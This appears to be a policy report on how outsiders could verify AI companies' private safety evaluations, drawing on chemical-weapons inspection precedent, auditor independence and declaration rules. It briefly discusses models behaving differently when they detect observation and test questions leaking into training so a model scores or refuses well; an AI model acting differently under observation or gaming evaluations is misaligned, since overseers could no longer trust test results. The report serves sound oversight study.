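# Verifying AI companies' private safety tests without exposing model weights or trade secrets

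## What AI companies claim about their safety tests, and what they need to keep secret

Verifying an AI safety test means checking, from outside the company that ran it, that the company ran the test as described and interpreted the result correctly. The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, test them for danger before release. They do most of this testing in private and publish a summary. Readers would need the model, the test questions and the record of each run to settle their doubts, but these stay inside the company. Often they should, because some of this material is valuable to rivals and some could help terrorists.

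Six AI companies have agreed, under a voluntary White House accord, to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). But according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, no standard for a rigorous audit existed in September 2026. The chemical industry has faced a comparable problem since the late 1990s, with international inspectors checking that commercial chemical plants are not making weapons while the plants' owners try to protect their trade secrets.

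### How a company tests a model and reports the result

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. During training, the company saves versions of the model called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, or whether its safeguards hold.

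*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual process in two stages. The company first tests whether the model has reached a threshold, a level of ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as by giving real help with a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds protections, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

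Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a typical example of what the public sees. A system card is the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-1, concerns whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns whether a model could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new weapons of these kinds.

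For the lower threshold, CB-1, Anthropic ran three automated tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic had set 0.80 as a notable score. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. In the third test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would evade screening by gene-synthesis companies. It met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, but even a "low concern" required all ten. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1 and applied the matching protections. It judged that the model does not cross CB-2, relying more on the opinions of experts who had worked with it.

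The card runs to more than 200 pages, but readers cannot check its results. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, and nobody outside the company has the full set of questions and transcripts or the exact model version Anthropic tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public reporting in general rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets anyone see whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some outside testers get access before release, but according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they often share one connection with a cap on its use, so they cannot run large or thorough tests in the time they have.

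### Four questions

Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, and use "evaluation" for measuring what a model or company is like. To verify an evaluation is therefore to check a claim about a measurement, and such a claim has several parts that can fail separately:

1. Was the test run?
2. Was it run on this model?
3. Was it run as described?
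4. Does the result support the claim?

Under the first question, invented tests are probably the smallest concern, and omissions are a bigger one. Anthropic states that it may skip costly work, such as uplift trials (experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task), for models that do not push the frontier. This is a reasonable way to save resources, but it means that when a result is missing, readers cannot tell whether the test was never run or the result was withheld because it was unfavorable.

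On the second question, the September card contradicts itself. In its summary of catastrophic risk findings, Anthropic wrote that it had run all the evaluations in that section on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it explained that several scores came from an earlier version without the safeguards. Anthropic had a good reason to use that version, since a model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly on them even if it could answer them. Anthropic also called the earlier version representative of the final one. It may well have been, but only someone with access to both checkpoints could measure the difference.

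Anthropic (2026) corrected a smaller error in its April card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, by removing a quotation that came from the older Claude Opus 4.6. Model names can also mislead. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, professional testers of the earlier Claude Fable 5 could not readily tell whether they were getting the full-strength model or a lesser version under the same name.

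The third question covers the exact prompts, the tools the model could use and the method of scoring. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors who repeat a company's test often find errors in how the company ran it, or scores that shift when a prompt is slightly reworded. According to Anthropic's card, when the company updated the software for its virology questions with images, Claude Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and they had no consequence because both models scored far above the human experts either way. But if a model were just under a threshold, a shift of that size could determine whether it crossed.

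Two careful people can accept every number and still disagree about the fourth question. One of Anthropic's exercises tested whether biologists without specialist knowledge, each working with the model and an expert in using it, could match specialists in planning a defence against an engineered crop disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model is not close to replacing scarce expertise, which is what CB-2 is about, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Another reader might take the same results as a sign that it is close. Results from five teams on one agricultural problem cannot settle the disagreement. To judge whether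 Anthropic weighed the evidence well, an outsider would need the submissions, the grades and enough knowledge of biology to understand them.

Much of what companies call external testing answers none of the first three questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* divides the company's outside work into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model directly. An independent evaluation produces new evidence about the model, which may be more useful than a check of the company's existing evidence. But even if the results agree, the company's own test could still have used the wrong checkpoint or a faulty scoring script. A review of methods is relevant to the fourth question, but it can miss a mistake made while running the test.

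### What has to stay secret, and from whom

The simplest way to answer all four questions would be to hand everything to the evaluator. Five kinds of information stand in the way.

The first secret a company has to protect is its model's weights. Competitors, criminals or foreign intelligence services that stole them would have the whole product and could run it without the company's filters or monitoring. Further training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic therefore lists security against weight theft among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. A leak during an inspection could cause the harm that the inspection was meant to prevent.

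Architecture (the design of the model) and training methods are more ordinary trade secrets. A competitor who learned them could avoid a good deal of expensive research. Anthropic describes its training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material, and *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the launch of Claude Mythos 5, lists the number of parameters, the architecture and the training methods as undisclosed. Evaluators can often work without these details. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should receive only the minimum information their task requires, which is sensible as long as the company doesn't decide alone what that minimum is.

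Hazardous findings need to be kept secret from almost everyone, because a record of a successful test may contain a working method for getting past the safeguards or a usable step towards a weapon. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already withhold details of their chemical, biological and nuclear threat scenarios for this reason. Both the company and a responsible evaluator want such findings kept secret.

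An audit involves customer data when it examines how a model behaves in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors cannot rely on testing environments alone and need to sample the model's behavior when it cannot detect that it is being observed. The obvious source of such samples is real users' conversations, but those users did not agree to let an auditor read their medical questions or their employer's source code. A leak would harm them directly and anger the company's customers.

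The fifth secret is the evaluator's unpublished test questions, which must be kept from the company. If the questions end up in training data, a later model may score well, or refuse in the right places, because it was trained on them. This could happen unintentionally, through a routine log of what testers typed. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, therefore asks in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* for guarantees that companies will not log its tests. It wants to share enough for companies to trust its results and fix the problems it finds, without revealing its full method.

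So both sides have something to protect, since the company cannot let the evaluator take the model away and the evaluator cannot let the company read the test. The same institute holds commercially sensitive information about unreleased models, along with its own knowledge of how to misuse them, and it divides its staff into groups that see only what they need. If an evaluator reports a dangerous result but will not show the questions, the company cannot find out whether they were fair.

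Because all five secrets are real, companies could also use them as excuses for withholding information. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside the company with the right to publish. The company could remove proprietary or security-sensitive passages, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that such removals would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

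### The chemical precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its drafters had to cover commercial industry as well as military arsenals, because ordinary commercial equipment can make the agents and nearly all the ingredients have peaceful uses. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress of how the treaty would affect American industry, gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink that can be converted into mustard agent in a single step.

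Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare their relevant chemical plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check the declarations. In 2002 it had about 200 inspectors from 68 countries, most of them chemical engineers or industrial chemists, according to *Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a review by an OPCW official (Manley, 2002). The treaty sorts plants into four classes, each with its own threshold for declaration.

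| Class | What the plants handle | Sites open to inspection in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents such as nerve and mustard agents, and their last-stage ingredients, with little or no peaceful use | 27 |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and key ingredients with significant commercial use, such as thiodiglycol | about 150 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes on a very large scale, such as phosgene, a weapon of the First World War | about 400 |
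| Other chemical production facilities | Organic chemicals on none of the three lists, at plants that might be able to make listed ones | about 4,000 |

American companies supported the ban on chemical weapons but feared its inspections. The inspectors would include citizens of competing countries, and a chemical firm's advantage often lies in small details, such as the order in which it feeds a reactor or a slight change of temperature at one step. In a trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Louisiana, the organisers told a company engineer who did not know the site to learn as much as possible. In two and a half days of looking around and reading plant records, the engineer gathered enough to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, since the engineer had no inspection duties and was only loosely supervised. It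 also reasoned that a real spy would find it easier to bribe an employee. Four years before the treaty came into force, it predicted that inspections might add only marginally to the existing threat of espionage, and that companies could manage the risk by preparing well. The treaty also allows managed access, which lets hosts cover what is sensitive as long as they still show that they comply.

AI closely resembles this case. In both, private firms make products that have a large legitimate market but could also help to kill many people. Inspectors look for evidence that a firm's or government's own statement is true, and the public must be able to rely on their answer without ever seeing the evidence. Both also have a staffing problem. The people best able to inspect a chemical plant, those trained by industry, were also the best able to take its secrets. Chiodo argues that an AI audit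 team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, which would make it capable of understanding any secret it came across.

The weapons inspectors' main analytical device can identify everything in a sample, including things of high commercial value that have nothing to do with weapons. Many companies had serious concerns about its routine use, and Manley reports that after more than 1,000 inspections, sampling was routine only at sites destroying old weapons. An evaluator with unrestricted access to a model's weights could similarly learn a great deal beyond the answer to the question at hand.

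The comparison is weakest on what is being inspected. An inspector can weigh and identify the substances in a plant, and the raw materials going in should roughly account for the product coming out. A model is information, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, with nothing missing to reveal the theft. The Monsanto engineer left with useful hints about a process, whereas someone who copied a model's weights would leave with the equivalent of the plant. The reassuring judgement of 1993 therefore does not apply to an arrangement that brings evaluators within reach of the weights.

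AI also lacks an agreed list of dangers. The chemical ban covers any toxic chemical without a legitimate use in the quantity produced, whether or not it is on the schedules, but routine inspection depends heavily on those lists. The British institute wrote that AI evaluators and companies still had to establish shared thresholds, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. Anthropic itself chose CB-1 and the score of 0.80. The closest chemical counterpart to an AI evaluation is an inspection in the fourth class, where inspectors examine what a plant can make. Even those inspectors look for signs of the chemicals on Schedule 1, while an AI evaluator has no such list.

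## Securing the right to inspect and choosing the evaluator

An outside evaluator needs access and funding before it can check a company's safety test. Governments settled both matters for chemical inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives companies little say in who inspects them. Most AI evaluators work by invitation, and the company can usually choose them, limit their work or decline to invite them back.

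### How the chemical treaty settles entry, choice and payment

Each government that joined the CWC accepted a duty to let OPCW inspectors into the declared plants on its territory. Companies are not parties to the treaty, so it also requires member states to pass laws that bind their own citizens and companies. The US Congress did this in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Officials first ask the plant's owner for consent, and if the owner refuses, they can ask a court for a warrant. A company can therefore insist on a warrant, but it cannot block an inspection that a court has approved. Congress left one large gap by allowing the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The treaty has no such exception, and arms control specialists warned that other governments might copy the American one.

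The OPCW chooses the inspectors, but states can object in advance. It sends each member state a list of its inspectors with their nationalities and ranks, and anyone the state does not reject in writing within 30 days counts as accepted. A state can therefore keep out someone it suspects of spying, but once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state can no longer remove anyone from that team. If a state rejects so many people that the OPCW cannot staff its inspections, the director-general can take the matter to the Executive Council, a committee of member states. A company that distrusts an inspector has to persuade its government to object.

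Member states fund the OPCW according to a scale based on their United Nations dues. A chemical company bears the cost of preparing for a visit and of its own staff's time, but it pays the inspectors nothing. By contrast, states that held old weapons had to pay the OPCW's costs of checking their destruction, but they could not choose a friendlier inspector.

Public funding did not protect the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from political pressure. In April 2002 its member states voted to dismiss its first director-general, José Bustani, after a campaign led by the United States, the largest contributor to the budget. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization later ruled the dismissal unlawful. A government-funded AI inspectorate would be less vulnerable to pressure from the companies than to pressure from its main donor.

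### Why inspections of biological plants never began

American chemical companies helped to shape the CWC. Their trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised negotiators during the 1980s, and member companies opened plants for trial inspections. The companies still worried about their secrets, but they had helped to write the protections, and in 1997 the association lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. The CWC restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and the association estimated that staying out would put as much as $600 million a year in American exports at risk.

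The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 a group of member states negotiated in Geneva on a protocol that would add them. In March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text that provided for declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July the United States rejected it and said that no redrafting would make it acceptable. The negotiations stopped, and in December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate.

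The American drug makers' association, PhRMA, had consistently opposed routine visits and would accept only investigations of specific suspicions. Its members' secrets were unusually easy to steal. A drug company may spend years breeding or engineering the microbe that makes its product, and someone who left with a few living cells could grow more. The recipe for feeding the microbe or the conditions in the tank might be nearly as valuable. Companies also feared that a visit by weapons inspectors might alarm customers even if the inspectors found nothing. Drug plants were used to government inspections, but those were done by national regulators, who answered to national courts if they leaked secrets.

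The US government shared this concern. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting that the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". The national security objection was that inspectors might expose American research on defences against germ weapons, some of which was secret. Mahley also argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. A brewery, a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment, a small amount of seed culture is enough to start production, and a plant can clean its tanks before visitors arrive.

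The states also disagreed about matters unrelated to company secrets. Iran and several other developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on exports of biological equipment, and the United States and its allies refused. Negotiators also disagreed about which laboratories states should declare, and about whether an investigation should need a majority vote to start or should go ahead unless a majority voted to stop it.

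Concern for trade secrets weakened the protocol, but doubts about whether it could work and the protection of secret defence research seem to have done more to end it. The CWC succeeded despite similar concerns about trade secrets, and European governments with large drug industries supported the protocol. By 2001 the negotiators had conceded much of what industry wanted, since Tóth's text gave the host country the final say over what visitors could see on a routine visit. Washington still rejected it. The concessions probably hurt the protocol indirectly, because every limit on the visits made it easier to argue that they would find nothing.

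So far, AI companies have behaved more like the chemical makers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI is backing a House bill that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic has already invited some in. But AI companies' main secret, the weights, is easy to copy, like a drug maker's production strain. They also lack the chemical makers' other motive, because no treaty cuts off their access to a market if they turn evaluators away.

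Insurers might eventually supply some of that pressure. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers cannot price catastrophic AI risks today because they have no trusted outside assessment, and that independent verification would let a market for this insurance form. A company that refused evaluation might then find insurance expensive or unavailable. This incentive is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it would be strong enough to make a company accept evaluation.

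### What gives an evaluator the right to enter an AI company

The most prominent US commitment is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories left open turning its steps into law later.

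Officials and the companies agreed the accord's first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment to board review is weaker. In the White House wording reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance. As Stan pointed out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

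A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditor's task is also unclear. In September, the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls worked, which a firm experienced in auditing procedures might do without testing a model. In the December statement, the auditor is to "monitor model safety", which seems to require people who can run evaluations. Unless the companies agree on which task they mean, two of them could hire very different auditors and both claim to have kept the promise.

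Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". The accord may still do some good, because journalists and employees can hold a company to a public date. But if a signatory turns an evaluator away, the evaluator cannot ask a court for a warrant.

State law goes further in one case. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, three states passed measures on AI auditors in 2026, but only the Illinois law, SB 315, obliges frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. It also has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. The other two states are still deciding who may act as an auditor:

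- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a public register and bans anyone who is not on it from selling or carrying out AI audits.
- Virginia's HB 797 tells a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors. If it works as intended, legislators should have a licensing bill before them in early 2027.

A register of auditors serves part of the purpose of the OPCW's list of inspectors by keeping out unqualified people. But a company that can pick any auditor on the register can still look for a lenient one.

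An earlier California law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them. It gives government bodies some power to check but does not require audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as a model for later laws in New York and Illinois, and concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system.

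OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan U.S. House bill that would replace the companies' invitations with a legal duty to admit evaluators. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as the example. FINRA is a private body that American brokerage firms have to join and fund, and a government agency supervises it. If an AI version worked the same way, companies would fund the body and it would send the evaluators, so no company could dismiss an evaluator it disliked. The danger is that the largest companies would write the rules for themselves and their smaller rivals.

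Musk has suggested that AI companies test each other's models. Rivals have the expertise and no wish to flatter one another, but they would also gain the most from seeing each other's trade secrets.

The European Union comes closest to the CWC's right of entry. Companies that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, as well as running their own tests. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. But the EU's AI Act applies whether or not a company signs, and following the code is a way to show compliance with it.

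Article 92 of the Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents a company has supplied are not enough or the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026. As under the CWC, the company does not decide whether it is inspected or who inspects it. But the Commission needs a reason to evaluate a model, whereas the OPCW can inspect declared plants routinely.

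A legal right to inspect does not by itself make a company act on the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's list includes agreed measurements, a way to tell outsiders about failed tests and a duty to fix the problems the tests find.

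### Who pays the evaluator, and what else the evaluator stands to lose

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, announced that the consulting firm Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic through Faculty, a specialist AI business. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. These sums are planned investments, not Accenture's fee. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company acknowledged pooled or government money would be better but said that neither yet exists.

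A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include foundations, private individuals and the AI Security Institute. AI companies do give METR free use of their models, which it describes as "significant free tokens".

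| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the inspector | Other ties to the inspected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC inspection of a chemical plant | Member states | The OPCW, from names the state has accepted | None |
| CWC check on the destruction of weapons | The state that held the weapons | The OPCW, from names the state has accepted | None |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Free use of AI companies' models |
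| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture, by agreement | Accenture is a major customer |

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an association of twelve research organisations. The signatories asked that an evaluator not belong to a frontier AI company, take any payment that depends on its findings, or have "other significant commercial business" with the company. They also asked that its funding continue after an unflattering report.

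Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. According to Stanciuc, it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI. A damaging report on Anthropic's models could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic's stated criteria also rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can reply that it is too large to depend on one client, and it may well survive losing this contract more easily than a small nonprofit would survive losing its main donor. It also knows how businesses use these models in practice, which few nonprofits do. But Accenture may still want to keep the contract even if it could manage without it.

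METR's position is better because Anthropic cannot cut its pay, but Anthropic could still end METR's access, and an evaluator of private models can do little without it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies technology and society, argues that no rule in AEF-1, the Forum's detailed standard for independent evaluations, can stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a present evaluation. The post also criticizes the standard's conflict-of-interest rules for overlooking recent employment at an AI company, past consulting for one and pending job offers, and for not requiring donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines, for example, a company offering its evaluator four times his salary.

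Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the shared staff and donors of the Forum's members in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a METR board member used to advise Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman regards such ties as evidence that industry has captured the evaluators. The ties are real conflicts of interest that disclosure alone will not remove, but they do not show that anyone has changed a finding. A field this small would also lose much of its expertise if it barred everyone who had worked at an AI company. The OPCW had the same problem with chemists and still recruited them from industry. Making evaluators wait for a period after leaving before they may join the company would address the job offer in Bak-Coleman's example without excluding former employees.

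In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, the law professor Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight at all. Judging by the two partnerships, much depends on what happens after the first seriously unwelcome report. If METR publishes one and keeps its access, that will be evidence of meaningful oversight that a written policy cannot provide in advance.

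### Choosing a reviewer, and the case for an inspectorate

The right evaluator also depends on the job. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) considers how an outsider could check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, the document that sets its danger thresholds and the protections it will apply. The paper's first practical question is who should conduct the review, and it offers a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer to each question. It warns that a review can create security risks and add to a company's costs.

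A large accounting or consulting firm is used to checking records and protecting clients' information, and could probably establish whether the company ran every test its framework called for, but it may not notice that a test was badly designed. A specialist such as METR is more likely to notice, though it has far fewer people. SecureBio, which Anthropic also lists among its evaluators, has expertise in biological threats that neither is likely to match. A government institute can handle classified information about weapons, but its priorities may change with the government. A company with several kinds of risk will probably need more than one evaluator. The Forum's signatories also asked for multiple evaluators, and wanted them to be free to publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.

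A system for assigning evaluators could borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Companies would pay a fixed levy into a common fund, and an independent body would choose evaluators from an approved list. Each company could object to particular people in advance, for example because they had recently worked for a competitor, but not after it learned who would examine a given model. If it objected to so many that no competent team remained, the body could overrule it. Companies would keep reasonable protection against spies but could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work. The system would need a law or a binding industry agreement, because a company could stop paying the levy under a voluntary one.

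An international inspectorate modeled on the OPCW would need much more. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most advanced AI systems and require audits. Member states would have to agree on what to inspect, pass laws that let foreign inspectors into their companies and pay for the staff. In return, they would gain the right to send inspectors into other countries' companies, which no state law or White House accord can offer.

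The failure of the biological protocol shows the risk of relying on company support alone. Even if every American AI company wanted an inspection body, the US government could refuse, and the inspectors would be of limited use without China's participation. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Days later Trump played down the prospect of closer cooperation, saying the United States was already ahead, Rugaber and colleagues reported.

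## Writing a declaration that can be checked

An evaluator with a right of entry still needs a precise statement to check. Suppose an invented company, Norbeck AI, announces that its newest model "poses low biological risk". An evaluator could spend weeks inside Norbeck without finding out whether this is true, because Norbeck has not said which version of the model it means, how it tested it, or what result would have counted as more than low risk.

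The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) avoids this problem by requiring governments to declare, in fixed fields, what each relevant plant makes and roughly how much. On routine inspections, inspectors then compare the plant with its declaration, so a vague or incomplete declaration weakens the inspection.

### What triggers a declaration

A chemical company reports to its own government, which sends the declaration to the OPCW. Whether a site has to report depends on which chemicals it handles and how much. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex) sets a separate threshold for each class of chemical.

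| Class | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | How the site reports the amount | Yearly amount that opens the site to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount, except at research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratories making less than 100 g | Exact quantities | Same as for declaration |
| Schedule 2 | More than 1 kg of the incapacitating agent BZ, 100 kg of other listed toxic chemicals, or 1 tonne of listed ingredients | Exact totals | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes respectively |
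| Schedule 3 | More than 30 tonnes | One of five ranges, from 30–200 tonnes to above 100,000 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
| Other chemical production facilities | More than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Ranges, the lowest being under 1,000 tonnes, or under 200 tonnes for the second group | More than 200 tonnes |

The thresholds are lower for more dangerous chemicals. The limit is lower for phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine because nerve and mustard agents contain these elements, so a plant used to handling them is closer to being able to make a weapon. A site must report a Schedule 2 chemical if it produced, processed or consumed more than the threshold amount in any of the previous three years, or expects to in the next year.

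A government must submit its first industry declaration within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. After that, it must report what its plants did each year within 90 days of the year's end. For Schedules 2 and 3, it must also report the plants' planned activities at least 60 days before the year begins, and any later addition at least five days before the work starts. The rules are stricter for Schedule 1, where Part VI of the annex requires a technical description of a new facility 180 days before it opens. Advance reports let inspectors time a visit for when a plant is making the chemical.

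### How thresholds and ranges limit what a company reveals

The system leaves out small users, and many declared sites will not receive a routine inspection. The OPCW (2025) reported that, at the end of 2024, governments had declared 457 Schedule 2 sites, of which only 229 handled enough of the chemicals to be open to inspection.

Declaring production as a range hides commercially useful detail. Under Part VIII of the annex, a Schedule 3 plant that made 250 tonnes of a chemical last year gives the same answer as one that made 950 tonnes. A competitor who saw the form could not work out the plant's market share or spare capacity. The inspectors lose little, because the first range ends at 200 tonnes, the threshold for inspections, so they can still see from the range whether they may visit.

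The annex requires exact totals and the plant's production capacity for Schedule 2 chemicals, but restricts who sees them. Other governments can request a list of declared sites with their owners, addresses, main activities and chemicals, but the tonnages and capacities stay with the OPCW. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), national trade figures do not identify companies or shipments, and a country that exported 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to one destination enters only "<30 tonnes".

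Most of the forms omit the most valuable information. Outside Schedule 1, a site declares what it makes and for what purpose, but not how it makes it. No declaration would have contained the details the engineer picked up in the Monsanto trial inspection.

### What went wrong with the chemical declarations

Manley reported in 2002 that only a few governments met the 30-day deadline for their first declarations, and that almost all of those later sent corrections. The OPCW itself had no approved secure computer system until late 2000, so its staff handled the confidential data on paper.

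The United States was about three years late with its industry declarations. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that let officials collect the data until October 1998, and the Commerce Department published the reporting rules only at the end of 1999. Routine inspectors can visit only declared sites, so American commercial plants were not inspected in the meantime. Britain, by contrast, normally ratifies a treaty only after Parliament has passed the powers to carry it out (Walker, 2024, *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation*). By July 2025, only 118 of the 193 member states had full national rules for declaring plants in the fourth class, and another 15 had partial ones, according to an OPCW (2025) survey.

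Late declarations have become routine. In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that reported on the previous year did so on time. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 72 states had reported on 2025, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Belgium's report on 2024 was only one day late, but Kuwait's was almost a year late.

Trade figures have caused more trouble. When one member state exports a listed chemical to another, both are supposed to report the amount, so the OPCW can compare the two reports without visiting either country. But in the reports on 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers above the threshold did not match, meaning that only one country reported the transfer or that the two figures differed by more than the threshold. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives 581 of 817 for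 2019.

Most of the causes the OPCW handbook lists for mismatched trade declarations are innocent. A cargo may leave in December and arrive in January, or a clerk may confuse kilograms with tonnes. Countries also understood "import" and "export" differently until they agreed on voluntary definitions in 2008.

Countries that apply slightly different rules to mixtures can report very different figures for the same shipment. The OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains that triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, is an ingredient of shampoos and household cleaners and can also be used to make nitrogen mustard. Suppose a country exports 100 tonnes of a mixture that is 40% triethanolamine. If it counts mixtures above 30% and the importing country counts only those above 50%, the exporter reports 40 tonnes, the importer reports none, and 40 tonnes appear to be missing. In 2000, member states agreed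 on a 30% limit for Schedule 3 and the Schedule 2 ingredients. They did not agree on a basic limit of 1% for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 until 2009, and some countries have continued to apply their own limits.

About 70% of the larger transfers fail to match, so a real diversion would be hard to tell from a clerical error. Production figures cause fewer problems, according to the handbook, but this may be partly because nobody else keeps a record to compare them with.

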